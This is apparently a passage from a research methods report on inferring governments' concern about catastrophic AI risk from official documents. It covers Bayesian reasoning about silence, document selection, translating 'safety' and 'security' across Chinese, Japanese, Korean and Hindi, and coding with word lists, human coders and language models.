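Now suppose that the prime minister's office has a rule that AI documents leave out catastrophe, and that every drafter follows it. Concerned governments have such a rule 70 percent of the time and unconcerned ones 95 percent. The first document's silence still lowers the estimate to 42 percent, but the reader can then predict that the other nine will also be silent. Each of those nine has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate stays at 42 percent.

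Fairfield and Charman's remedy is to judge each piece of evidence in light of the pieces already counted. In a study of a Chilean tax reform, they treated similar accounts of the same events from a finance ministry official and a former president as one piece of evidence, because the two had presumably talked to each other. Similar statements from two ministries that clear each other's drafts should likewise count as one piece of evidence.

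In practice, some concerned governments will have a rule of silence and others won't. Suppose half of them never mention catastrophe and the other half mention it in 60 percent of their documents, independently each time. The omission rate for a single document is still 70 percent. Suppose also that 95 percent of unconcerned governments never mention it and the rest always do. Starting from 50 percent, the estimate then falls as follows:

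| Silent documents read | Estimate of concern |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 10 | 34% |

The estimate never falls below 34 percent, no matter how many documents the reader collects, because concerned governments with a rule of silence would have produced the same documents.

Even slight dependence between observations affects how much they should change an estimate. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026) work through an invented case with twelve observations, nine of which favour one explanation and three its rival. If the observations are independent, together they are 20.67 times as probable under the favoured explanation as under its rival. A correlation of only 0.02 between each pair cuts that to 13.78, and a correlation of 0.30 cuts it to 2.21. Correlation also makes lopsided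 results more likely to occur by chance. When the underlying evidence is evenly split, at least nine of twelve observations will favour a given explanation 7.3 percent of the time if they are independent, and 29.3 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.30.

How much silence should change an estimate depends on how many separate decisions a government made to leave catastrophic risk out of its documents. Documents from offices that don't approve each other's drafts, or from before and after a change of government, are more likely to reflect separate decisions than ten publications from one ministry in one year.

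### One text and two unknowns

The calculations so far assumed we know how willing a concerned government is to voice its worry. A researcher actually has to estimate both that willingness and the concern, and can't do so from one text. Suppose 15 of 100 governments mention catastrophe in their strategies, and that unconcerned governments never do. It might be that 15 are concerned and all of them say so, that 50 are concerned and 30 percent of those say so, or that all 100 are concerned and 15 percent say so. The documents would look the same in each case. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even perfect data of this kind would fit more than one answer.

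Ecologists have a similar problem when they look for an animal and don't find it. In *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) used records from 32 wetland sites in Maryland to estimate that American toads lived at 49 percent of the sites, 44 percent more than the share where observers had recorded them. For spring peepers, a small frog, the estimate was 85 percent against 83 percent observed, so observers had missed them at very few sites.

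The method relies on repeat visits. If toads turn up on some visits to a site and not on others, ecologists can estimate how often observers miss toads that are there. If observers detect them on 30 percent of visits, they will miss them on three visits in a row 34 percent of the time (0.7 to the power of 3), and the ecologists can correct for that. But repeat visits would not reveal a toad that never calls, and reading more documents would not reveal concern in a ministry with a standing rule of silence. Governments also produce false positives, since an unconcerned one may repeat an ally's warning.

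To separate concern from willingness, a researcher needs cases where one changes and the other probably doesn't. Five kinds of comparison could help, though each has a weakness.

| What changes | What should stay the same | What could spoil the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The audience: the same officials address investors and safety partners in the same month | Concern | The partners reward governments that profess worry |
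| The cost of speaking: a large trading partner starts to discuss catastrophe openly | Concern | The partner's arguments persuade the officials |
| The evidence of danger: a serious AI accident | Willingness to voice a given level of worry | The accident makes the subject easier to mention |
| The speaker's position: a minister leaves office | What the minister believed while in office | The minister remembers having been more far-sighted |
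| The subject: the same ministry writes about pandemics and about AI | Willingness to name disasters | AI has investors to reassure and pandemics don't |

*Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2015) makes a comparison of the second kind, using a political purge in Shanghai that coincided with a nationwide Chinese survey in 2006. It separately measures the political support that people expressed and the support that they actually felt, and finds that expressed support rose dramatically after the purge. Anyone who measured only expressed support could have mistaken a change in what people would say for a change in what they thought.

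A second venue helps only if the researcher knows roughly how frank officials are there. Suppose a government's strategy doesn't mention catastrophe, but its officials raise it in a closed meeting, as 80 percent of concerned governments and 5 percent of unconcerned ones would. If those percentages hold whatever the strategy contained, the combined likelihood ratio is (0.70 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.05), or about 11.8, and the estimate is 92 percent. Without the silent strategy it would have been 94 percent, so the silence barely lowers it. But if 40 percent of unconcerned governments, instead of 5 percent, would profess worry to please their hosts, the estimate drops to about 60 percent.

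### Can the hypothesis of hidden concern be refuted?

Bayes' rule limits how much silence can support a claim of hidden concern. This helps answer the sceptic's objection that defenders of such a claim can make it impossible to refute by explaining every silent document as concealment. Suppose they claim that concerned governments never mention catastrophe in public. A silent strategy then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95 and raises the estimate from 50 to only 51 percent, because unconcerned governments are also silent 95 percent of the time. The claim would also imply, absurdly, that a strategy full of warnings proves its government is unconcerned.

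How strongly an observation counts against the claim depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove at a murder scene. It is strong evidence against him if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. If the claim is that a finance ministry omits catastrophe to keep investors calm, and the rival explanation is that its ministers aren't worried, several observations would count against the claim:

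- Officials stay silent in closed meetings with partners who would welcome the worry and keep it confidential.
- Released drafts of the strategy contain no passage on catastrophe for anyone to have deleted.
- Investors begin asking governments how they would handle an AI catastrophe, and the ministry's documents don't change.
- Ministers who have left office, and have nothing to lose by speaking, say that they considered the danger and thought it far-fetched.
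- The government turns down cheap precautions that a worried government would want.

Each of these could happen to a worried government, but they would be more common if the government was unworried.

Defenders can still say that the government hides its worry from its partners and its own drafters too. In the closed-meeting example, the 20 percent of concerned governments that stayed silent might be hiding their worry from everybody. The remaining 17 percent estimate would then represent only such governments, and another silent meeting wouldn't lower it. But silence doesn't add much support for total concealment either. The odds of total concealment against lack of concern were 1 to 5 before the meeting (10 percent against 50) and 1 to 4.75 after it. Because this version of the hypothesis fits every possible statement, its plausibility stays about the same, and only the government's conduct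 could still count for or against it.

### Where the probabilities could come from

Researchers could best estimate the omission rates from past cases in which archives have since revealed what governments privately feared, by counting how often worried governments kept quiet in public. They could also check how the government being studied wrote about other dangers, such as pandemics. Former officials could estimate how often a worry they knew about would have stayed in a document through clearance, although they may misremember.

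Coded documents can rule out some combinations of guesses. Suppose half of all governments are concerned, and that 70 percent of concerned governments and 95 percent of unconcerned ones omit the risk from their strategies. Then 82.5 percent of strategies should be silent. If only 60 percent are, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. We can't tell which from the count alone, because different combinations of assumptions can produce the same share of silent strategies (the identification problem).

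People who agree on which way evidence points can still differ enormously in how strong they think it is. In their twelve-observation case, López and colleagues imagine a researcher who rates ordinary observations at 5 to 1 and a revealing secret memo at 50 to 1. Combined, the observations favour the researcher's explanation by 156,250 to 1. A colleague who agrees on which side each observation supports, but rates the ordinary ones at 1.5 to 1 and the memo at 2 to 1, gets about 15 to 1.

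López and colleagues propose counting how many observations favour each side instead of guessing how strong each one is. For the twelve observations, they report ratios of 2.73 and 20.67, one of which gives the rival explanation the benefit of the doubt. The method works poorly for silent documents. If ten silent documents all count as pointing to low concern, its formulas give ratios of 186 and 2,047 in favour of low concern. The omission rates of 70 and 95 percent give only about 21, even if the documents are independent. The method assumes that if a government were concerned, at least half of all the evidence a researcher could find would point to concern, but a concerned government that mentions catastrophe in only 30 percent of its documents violates that assumption.

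Their test for a biased search is more useful because it measures how much easier evidence for one side would have to be to find before the conclusion changed. In the twelve-observation case, a 1 percent difference drops the result below their threshold for strong evidence, unless the memo is given more weight than an ordinary observation. Anyone can download a government's AI strategy, but the minutes of its closed meetings are hard to get, so a researcher will have far more public documents that don't mention catastrophic risk than records of officials discussing it in private.

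When the probabilities are guesses, a researcher can report a range. Suppose concerned governments omit catastrophe from their strategies 50 to 90 percent of the time, and unconcerned ones 90 to 99 percent. One strategy that omits it then moves an estimate of 50 percent to between 34 and 50 percent, so the omission may not lower the estimate at all. Suppose also that concerned governments don't mention catastrophe in a closed meeting 10 to 60 percent of the time, and unconcerned ones 90 to 99 percent. Silence in one such meeting then lowers the same estimate to between 9 and 40 percent, a drop even at the top of the range.

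Fairfield and Charman object that a range is still arbitrary, since its ends are guesses too. A researcher can partly answer this by also reporting what assumptions a stronger conclusion would require. For example, a single strategy that doesn't mention catastrophe would cut the estimate from 50 to 25 percent only if concerned governments left catastrophe out less than about 32 percent of the time. Readers who find that implausible can reject the stronger conclusion without agreeing on an exact figure. Huang argues, in a thesis on evidence in the historical sciences, that comparing likelihoods is appropriate even where people can compare them only imprecisely.

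Numbers can also give a false impression of precision, as Fairfield and Charman warn. But Bennett (2022), reviewing a later book of theirs in *A Seminal Achievement*, favours explicit probabilities because they expose judgements that researchers had to make anyway. Publishing the likelihood ratio separately from the final estimate lets readers apply it to their own initial opinions of a government. The researcher should also state how many separate decisions the documents represent, because with ten silent documents that number can affect the estimate more than the omission rates do.

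## Choosing the documents and matching terms across languages

A researcher's choice of documents can determine how worried a government appears. Suppose a government has published 20 documents on AI. Twelve are strategies and company guidelines that never mention catastrophe, and four are ministers' speeches, one of which does. The other four are joint declarations and reports from its AI safety institute, all of which mention it. The share of documents mentioning catastrophe is then 0 percent for the strategies and guidelines, 25 percent for the whole set, and 100 percent for the declarations and institute reports. All three figures are accurate, and better coding would not remove the differences because each figure describes a different set of documents.

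### What each kind of document is for

The omission rates in the previous section depend on the type of document. The expectations below are judgements.

| Document | Purpose | Would a worried government mention catastrophe in it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI strategy | Sets out plans for growth, skills, research and public services | Sometimes, in a passage on risk |
| Statute | Creates duties, powers and penalties | Seldom in the duties themselves, more often in a preamble |
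| Ministerial speech | Addresses one audience on one occasion | Quite likely before safety researchers, unlikely at a trade fair |
| Parliamentary answer | Responds to a member's question | Usually only if a member asks about it |
| Risk register | Ranks things that could go wrong | Probably, unless the register looks only a few years ahead |
| Safety-institute report | Describes tests and research on advanced AI | Probably, but it reflects the views of technical staff more than ministers |
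| Joint declaration | Records wording that several governments accept | Only if the other delegations agree |

Comparative studies often use AI strategies, which are public and easy to find. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, identified 95 countries with national AI strategies and coded 74 documents. Sixty-eight endorsed the ethical use of AI, while only 15 had national security as a goal. The second figure may understate how often governments connect AI with national security, because the study admitted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered a whole country. This ruled out the AI strategy of Canada's defence department, for example. Faveri and Bhasin suggest in a footnote that governments may deal with national security in separate strategies. Governments may also cover catastrophic risk in other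 documents, such as a security review or an emergency plan.

The dates also matter, because 51 of the 74 strategies appeared before 2023, the year of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration. A 2019 strategy that doesn't mention extinction is some evidence about how concerned the government was then, but hardly any about how concerned it is today.

Studies of legislation can also miss concern by leaving out the text that expresses it. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, describe an archive whose annotators code only operative text, meaning the parts of a document that do something, such as create a duty. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied rules for AI models that can perform many different tasks. They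 counted a provision only if it acted on a risk specific to such models, and left it out if the risk merely motivated it. These criteria suit studies of what the law requires, but a study of concern needs the excluded passages, because legislators who fear a catastrophe are most likely to mention it when they explain why they are legislating.

Schwab and colleagues also excluded defence and national security documents. Governments often don't publish these, so a researcher who finds none can't tell whether any exist. This gap is more serious for a study of governments' concern, because defence ministries and security councils are among the bodies most likely to write about mass death.

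A government can sign joint texts that differ sharply in the risks they cover. Britain signed both the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "catastrophic" harm, and the Council of Europe's convention, the only binding international treaty on AI. Schwab and colleagues found that the convention does not address loss of control or AI's potential to help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a researcher used only one of these texts, the result for Britain would depend on which one they chose.

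### One document per country

*How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, 2026) compares 56 countries using one document from each, the country's most recent national strategy. Antoine and Chalmers used x.Machina, a database of AI policies that they co-founded, and scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring isn't based on keywords, so two strategies can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary.

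A clustering procedure then grouped countries with similar profiles into four clusters. India, Japan and Singapore are in a cluster with China, Argentina, Estonia and others, in which economic and public-sector themes have more weight. South Korea is in a different cluster with France, Germany and Canada, where ethics and regulation are more prominent. The clusters provide little evidence about concern, because none of the eight themes is safety. A warning about loss of control would presumably raise a strategy's score for ethics or regulation, if it changed any score.

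For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which put the country in a growth-oriented group with Britain, Brazil and Bangladesh. They write that the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would place it elsewhere on the map, but don't say where.

The two texts also treat risk differently. In the plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration wrote that the inner workings of the most advanced systems "are poorly understood" and called for research on interpreting and controlling them. It also wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", a passage that Bullock singles out for praise in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House's later *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven subjects,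 including child protection, copyright and overriding state AI laws. It addresses the risks of the most advanced models in only one bullet point, which asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand these models and plan for "potential concerns".

If a researcher codes only the latest document each time, American concern appears to fall steeply within eight months. It may have fallen, but much of the difference could come from comparing two kinds of document. The plan mostly assigns work to federal agencies, including the ones that test AI models, while the recommendations ask Congress for legislation. It would be fairer to compare the plan with the next such plan, or the recommendations with an earlier request to Congress.

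The choice of themes can also change how countries are grouped. An earlier study, Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated 34 countries as high, medium or low on six attributes and gave Sweden and the United Arab Emirates identical profiles. Antoine and Chalmers put those two countries in different groups. The studies scored different attributes and probably used different editions of the strategies, so it isn't clear which difference caused the disagreement.

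Using one strategy per country also leaves out a lot of available material. Researchers at George Mason University analysed departmental documents from 38 countries without using the national plans. If a study has room for only one document per country, it should use the same type of document from the same period for every country. It should also code a second document for a few countries and report how much their positions change.

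### "Safety" and "security" in four languages

In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" means protection from people who intend harm, although writers mix the two. Other languages divide these ideas differently. The official names of laws and public bodies are a convenient way to check a translation of these terms, because governments publish the names in both English and the original language.

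| Language | Main terms | Official names that show the usage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 安全 (*anquan*): safety and security | 食品安全法, Food Safety Law; 国家安全法, National Security Law |
| Japanese | 安全 (*anzen*): safety; 安全保障 (*anzen hoshō*): national security; セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*): mostly information security | 国家安全保障会議, National Security Council; AIセーフティ・インスティテュート, AI Safety Institute |
| Korean | 안전 (*anjeon*): safety; 보안 (*boan*): security, especially of information; 안보 (*anbo*): national security | 인공지능안전연구소, AI Safety Institute; 국가보안법, National Security Act; 국가안보실, Office of National Security |
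| Hindi | सुरक्षा (*suraksha*): safety and security; संरक्षा (*sanraksha*): safety in some technical fields | खाद्य सुरक्षा (*khadya suraksha*), used for both the food safety authority and the food security act; रेल संरक्षा आयोग, Commission of Railway Safety |

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator into English has to choose. Chatham House quotes China's interim rules on AI as "placing equal emphasis on development and security", but the original phrase, 发展和安全并重, could equally be translated with "development and safety". A coder working from the English might file the sentence under national security with the first translation and under product safety with the second.

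Translating the English back into Chinese would not expose a wrong choice, because "safety" and "security" both become *anquan*. Schwab and colleagues used back-translation, with experts to settle disagreements, for Korean and three other languages their team couldn't read well. This catches many errors, but a coder also needs to see what the original sentence is about. If the sentence mentions attackers, *anquan* probably means security, and if it mentions malfunctions, it probably means safety. If it mentions neither, the coder should record the term as undetermined.

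Japanese has separate terms for safety and security, but they share characters. The language is written without spaces between words, so a search for *anzen* (safety) also finds every mention of *anzen hoshō* (national security). The same search misses the name of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which spells the English word "safety" phonetically. A similar problem arises in Korean, where the name of South Korea's National Security Council (국가안전보장회의) contains *anjeon* (safety).

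Japanese officials also often pair *anzen* with 安心 (*anshin*), which means peace of mind, and English versions often translate the pair as "safe and secure". This translation loses the idea of reassuring the public and suggests protection from attackers. A coder who reads the English could mistake a promise that people needn't worry for a statement about security threats.

Many official translations carry disclaimers. Japanese ministries label many English versions provisional or tentative, and India's Press Information Bureau describes its English texts of the prime minister's Hindi speeches as approximate translations. Ministries sometimes translate only a summary of a long strategy, which is less likely to include minor themes. They may also adapt the English version for foreign readers. If officials left a sentence about loss of control out of the translation, the omission would be good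 evidence that they treat the two audiences differently, but a researcher could find it only by reading both versions.

Working only in English also removes whole countries from a sample. Faveri and Bhasin excluded 11 strategies because they were not in English, and acknowledge that they may have missed distinctive goals as a result. The problem hardly arises for Singapore, because its government works in English. Indian ministries also draft most AI policy in English, although ministers often speak in Hindi.

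### A list of terms, from explicit to ambiguous

Word lists can fail even in the original language. A search for "existential" and "extinction" would miss Josephine Teo's remark to safety researchers about "loss of control", and both passages about risk in the American plan. Governments may also avoid a particular label. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration has made clear that it disapproves of the concept of "AI safety", and the phrase appears nowhere in the plan. But the plan has sections on controlling and evaluating AI models, which Steptoe reads as indirect references to safety under the heading of national security. Counting only the phrase "AI safety" would therefore mistake a change of vocabulary for a change of policy.

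A better list runs from explicit terms to ambiguous ones, and treats each match as a reason to read the passage.

| Tier | Terms to search for | A false match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Catastrophe by name | extinction, existential risk, catastrophe, mass casualties, collapse of civilisation | "Catastrophic forgetting", a technical term for an AI model losing old skills as it learns new ones |
| 2. A route to catastrophe | loss of control, human control, resisting shutdown, self-improving AI, biological or nuclear weapons | "Loss of control" over personal data, a common phrase in privacy law |
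| 3. Severity without a scenario | serious harm, severe risk, systemic risk, irreversible damage | "Systemic risk" in a passage about bank failures |
| 4. Broad or ambiguous terms | national security, safety, security, frontier AI, robustness, control | "National security" as a reason why American states shouldn't regulate AI development |

The last false match comes from the White House recommendations of March 2026, which also show why searches should use whole phrases where possible. In that document, "control" alone matches parents' control over children's accounts, and "harm" alone matches self-harm among minors.

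A passage may use a search term in the intended sense and still not describe a catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues treat a system as out of control if people can't reliably correct, interrupt or shut it down, among other criteria, and a trading program could meet that description without killing anyone. If a passage on loss of control mentions neither mass death nor societal collapse, the coder should record it separately, because dropping it would hide a possible sign of concern and counting it in full would overstate that concern.

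The order of the searches matters too. Schwab and colleagues looked for loss of control and weapons before testing whether a document dealt with general-purpose AI. When they tested for that first, they tended to exclude broadly worded documents before reaching the relevant provision.

Each language needs its own list of search terms, and translating the English list with a dictionary is a poor way to build it. "Loss of control" may appear as 失控 (*shikong*) in Chinese, 制御不能 (*seigyo funō*) in Japanese or 통제 상실 (*tongje sangsil*) in Korean. Japanese writers also describe AI that escapes control as 暴走 (*bōsō*), or "running wild", which a literal translation would miss. But searching for *bōsō* also produces false matches, because it is part of the Japanese word for motorcycle gangs. The Korean and Hindi words for "control" can cause the same problem. Korean *tongje* appears in the standard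 phrase for a company's internal controls, and Hindi नियंत्रण (*niyantran*) is in the name of India's Central Pollution Control Board.

### A sampling rule

A researcher should settle the following points before reading the documents, so that the results can't influence the choice.

1. **State the population.** For Japan, this might be every public text on AI from the cabinet, the ministries, parliament and the AI Safety Institute between January 2023 and September 2026, plus every joint declaration on AI that Japan joined in that period.
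2. **Include every document type, and report each type separately.** If there are too many speeches or parliamentary answers to read, draw a random sample within that type. Classified defence papers belong in the description of the population as unobserved, and the researcher shouldn't count them as silent.
3. **Separate silence from an incomplete search.** Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after they had searched every class of source and an outside expert had reviewed the results without identifying anything further. Otherwise they wrote "coverage uncertain". Only a confirmed absence should count as silence.
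4. **Keep dates and versions, including drafts.** South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, and Schwab and colleagues found no other document there that met their criteria. A withdrawn draft has no legal force, but it can still contain a worry that officials later removed.
5. **Code the original language.** Keep the official translation beside it, note whether the government calls it provisional, and record any sentence about severe risk that appears in only one of the two.

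## Coding documents by word list, by human reader and by language model

After choosing the documents, a researcher has to decide which passages count as mentions of catastrophic AI risk. A computer can search for listed words, people can read the documents and apply written rules, or a language model can apply the same rules. All three methods make mistakes, and because mentions of catastrophe are rare, even a small error rate can change the results a lot.

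### Counting listed terms

The simplest procedure is to search the documents by computer for a list of terms, such as the tiered list in the previous section. The researcher then reports either the number of matches or the share of documents with at least one match. A strategy that repeats "catastrophic" nine times in one paragraph adds nine to the number of matches but counts as only one document in the share.

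Researchers can also use a word list to find passages for closer reading. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They searched the companies' documents for 165 terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfake", and kept up to 2,000 characters of text around each match. They merged matches within 1,000 characters of each other, so a paragraph that repeated a term counted once. This gave them 7,085 passages to code.

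A word count is perfectly reliable, since the same list and the same text always produce the same number, but its validity depends on the list. To choose keywords for finding documents, Saeri and colleagues collected known relevant documents from ten companies by hand. They then scored sets of keywords on sensitivity (the share of relevant documents that a search finds) and precision (the share of the documents found that are relevant). They prioritized sensitivity, which makes sense when people will check the results, because a reader can discard an irrelevant document but can't code one that the search missed.

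### Human coders and a codebook

Human coding starts with a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. At least two people independently code the same sample of passages, and the researcher calculates how often they agree. The coders discuss their disagreements, revise the codebook and try again on a new sample. Once agreement is high enough, they divide up the remaining documents.

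The definitions are hard to write. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared four codebooks that researchers use to identify protests in news reports. One includes riots and labour strikes, while another excludes both. A sentence about angry young people smashing shop windows therefore describes a protest under one codebook but not the other. Both definitions are valid because they serve different research questions. Definitions of catastrophe can differ in the same way, as the CNAS definition showed.

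The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of passages to which two coders give the same code. It is misleading for rare categories, because two coders who almost never use a category will agree on most passages by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example below, two coders read 100 paragraphs for a common category, such as economic growth, and for a rare one, such as catastrophe.

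| | Common category | Rare category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraphs that each coder marks | 50 | 4 |
| Paragraphs that both mark | 48 | 2 |
| Paragraphs that neither marks | 48 | 94 |
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 92.3% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The coders agree on 96 percent of paragraphs in both cases. But for the rare category, both coders marked only two of the six paragraphs that at least one of them had marked. A similar result occurred in practice in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a study of open-source software projects, where a reliability check on one risk category found 95 percent agreement but a kappa of 0.487.

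A low kappa often means that the codebook needs revision. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which tests methods of generating research questions in astronomy, human raters reached a kappa of only 0.17 when judging what had become of a question. The paper concludes that its category definitions left too much open. It recommends using fewer categories, giving raters criteria they can check, and measuring human agreement before scoring a model against human answers.

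### A language model checked against people

In model coding, the researcher gives a language model the codebook and each passage, and asks it for a code and the words that justify it. People independently code a random sample of the same passages. The researcher then checks whether the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

Saeri and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decide whether each passage acknowledged any AI risk. If it did, the model chose from a list of 24 risks and quoted its evidence. On a random sample of 500 passages, kappa for the first decision ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual human coders, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of humans. For the choice of risks, they measured agreement as the number of labels two coders shared divided by the number that either had used. This averaged 0.51 to 0.76 between model and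 human, and 0.48 to 0.64 between humans. A person then reviewed the evidence for every company and every risk before deciding whether the company had acknowledged that risk.

Models did less well in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), where people rating 280 papers for relevance reached a kappa of 0.31 with each other, but the highest kappa between a person and a model was 0.17. Evidence from political science is more encouraging. According to the summary *AI Reads Politics*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) averaged several models' estimates of parties' positions and found that they correlated highly with country specialists' ratings. When the models coded coalition agreements, their results fitted standard theories of how governments form better than hand-coded results did. That comparison tests more than reliability because it checks the codes against something outside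 the text.

Checking one model against another is a poor substitute for checking it against people, because models may share mistakes. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* found that every pair of models agreed more strongly than any model did with a human. Kappa between models was about 0.6, roughly three times what the comparison with humans supported.

Model coding also makes it easy to skip defining a category. Halterman and Keith point out that human coders ask questions the researcher has to answer, such as whether labour strikes count as protests. A model given only the word "protest" will produce plausible labels even if the researcher hasn't settled those questions.

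Researchers should examine false positives and false negatives separately, because they can cancel out and leave the total correct. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open-source models on classifying social media posts. One model got the overall share of hateful posts exactly right, although it had missed many hateful posts and wrongly flagged many harmless ones. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of online attitudes to homelessness, warns that a model can have a respectable kappa and still use a category too often or too rarely.

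Kotte also found that all three models labelled too many posts about abortion as neutral and underestimated opposition to it by 24 to 40 percentage points. Larger models may do better, but a similar bias would be a serious problem in coding government documents, because officials often express worry in mild language.

### One paragraph coded three ways

This invented paragraph could come from a national AI strategy:

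> Artificial intelligence will help power companies predict catastrophic failures in ageing turbines. The public must be able to trust AI, and everyone should share in its benefits. Before releasing the most advanced systems, developers will demonstrate that operators can interrupt them at any time. Some harms from such systems could never be undone.

Suppose the codebook has three codes. "Catastrophe" applies to passages that present AI as a possible cause of mass death or lasting societal collapse. "Loss of control" applies to passages about people's ability to correct, interrupt or shut down AI that don't mention harm on that scale. "Neither" applies to all other passages. The word list contains "catastrophic", "extinction", "loss of control", "shutdown" and "irreversible". The human and model results below are also invented, but plausible.

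| Procedure | Code | Words that decided it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | Catastrophe | "catastrophic failures" |
| First human coder | Loss of control | "operators can interrupt them" |
| Second human coder | Catastrophe | "could never be undone" |
| Model given only the question "Does this express concern about catastrophic AI risk?" | Catastrophe | "could never be undone" |
| Model given the revised codebook | Loss of control | "operators can interrupt them" |

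The word list matches a sentence about AI preventing turbine failures. It misses the two relevant sentences because the writer used "interrupt" instead of "shutdown" and "never be undone" instead of "irreversible".

The human coders disagree about the last sentence. The second coder interprets permanent harm from the most advanced systems as societal collapse, but a single wrongful death is also permanent. After discussion, the coders add a rule that permanent harm counts as catastrophe only if the passage also indicates its scale, and they agree on the code "loss of control". The model assigns the same code once it has the new rule.

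The word list and the second coder agree, but for unrelated reasons. Their agreement would still raise an agreement statistic, so it is useful to record the words on which each code is based. A stricter rule could miss real concern, because the official who wrote the last sentence may have been thinking of extinction but expressed it mildly.

### The MIT and CSET mapping

The largest project to code AI governance documents by risk is a collaboration between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted a method of coding documents in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. CSET reports that they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code over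 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since extended the coding to more than 1,000 documents, using a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026.

The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 means it sets out measures against the risk with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph. The scale is designed to measure governance, so it measures alarm poorly. A document that warned of human extinction in two sentences and proposed nothing would get a 2, the same as one that mentioned the risk in passing.

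The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most covered risks across the archive are security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare and rights, risks from interactions between multiple AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

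The categories closest to catastrophic risk fall between these extremes. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores to study 684 American federal documents with major activity between January 2020 and January 2026, including proposals that never became law.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with a score of 3 |
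| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Interactions between multiple AI systems | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

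More of these documents mention dangerous capabilities than unfair discrimination, which is surprising if one expects official texts to keep to responsible-AI language. But the dangerous capabilities category covers any ability that increases AI's potential to cause mass harm, including persuasion and political strategy as well as weapons development. The category of AI pursuing its own goals includes systems that merely exploit a flaw in how their developers reward them, which need not harm anybody. So neither figure is the number of documents that mention catastrophe as defined in this report. Hung and colleagues also give every document equal weight, so a minor bill counts as much as a major executive order.

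The model tends to find risks that aren't there, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the model overstates coverage when documents contain governance-related language. Under the coding rules, a document covers governance failure only if it describes how oversight might fail, so setting up an oversight body doesn't count. The team wrote on its *AI Governance Map* page that the model understood this category too poorly to support the category's high ranking. The published appendix in Hung and colleagues also swaps the definitions of "fraud" and "weapons". This may be only a slip in the table, but if a model's instructions contained the same error, it could code both risks wrongly in every document.

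A pilot on six documents can't show much about how well the model detects mentions of rare risks. If the researchers had drawn the six at random from documents like the 684, the chance that none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals would have been 71 percent (0.944 to the power of 6). They probably chose the documents more deliberately, but the pilot still gave the model few chances to miss such a mention. A systematic validation study is under way.

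The six pilot documents came from American jurisdictions, and most of the archive is in English and from the United States. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the part of CSET that runs AGORA, lists this imbalance among the archive's main limitations. The map therefore provides little evidence about India, Singapore, Japan or South Korea, and the pilot did not test how well the model would code their documents.

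A different choice of categories and documents can also reverse the ranking. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scores prominent AI policies on how far they address each of eight categories of risk, and reserves the top score of 3 for attempts at enforceable provisions. Alignment and control has the highest average, though it is only 1.04, and long-term and existential risk averages 0.67.

### Measuring emphasis and emotion

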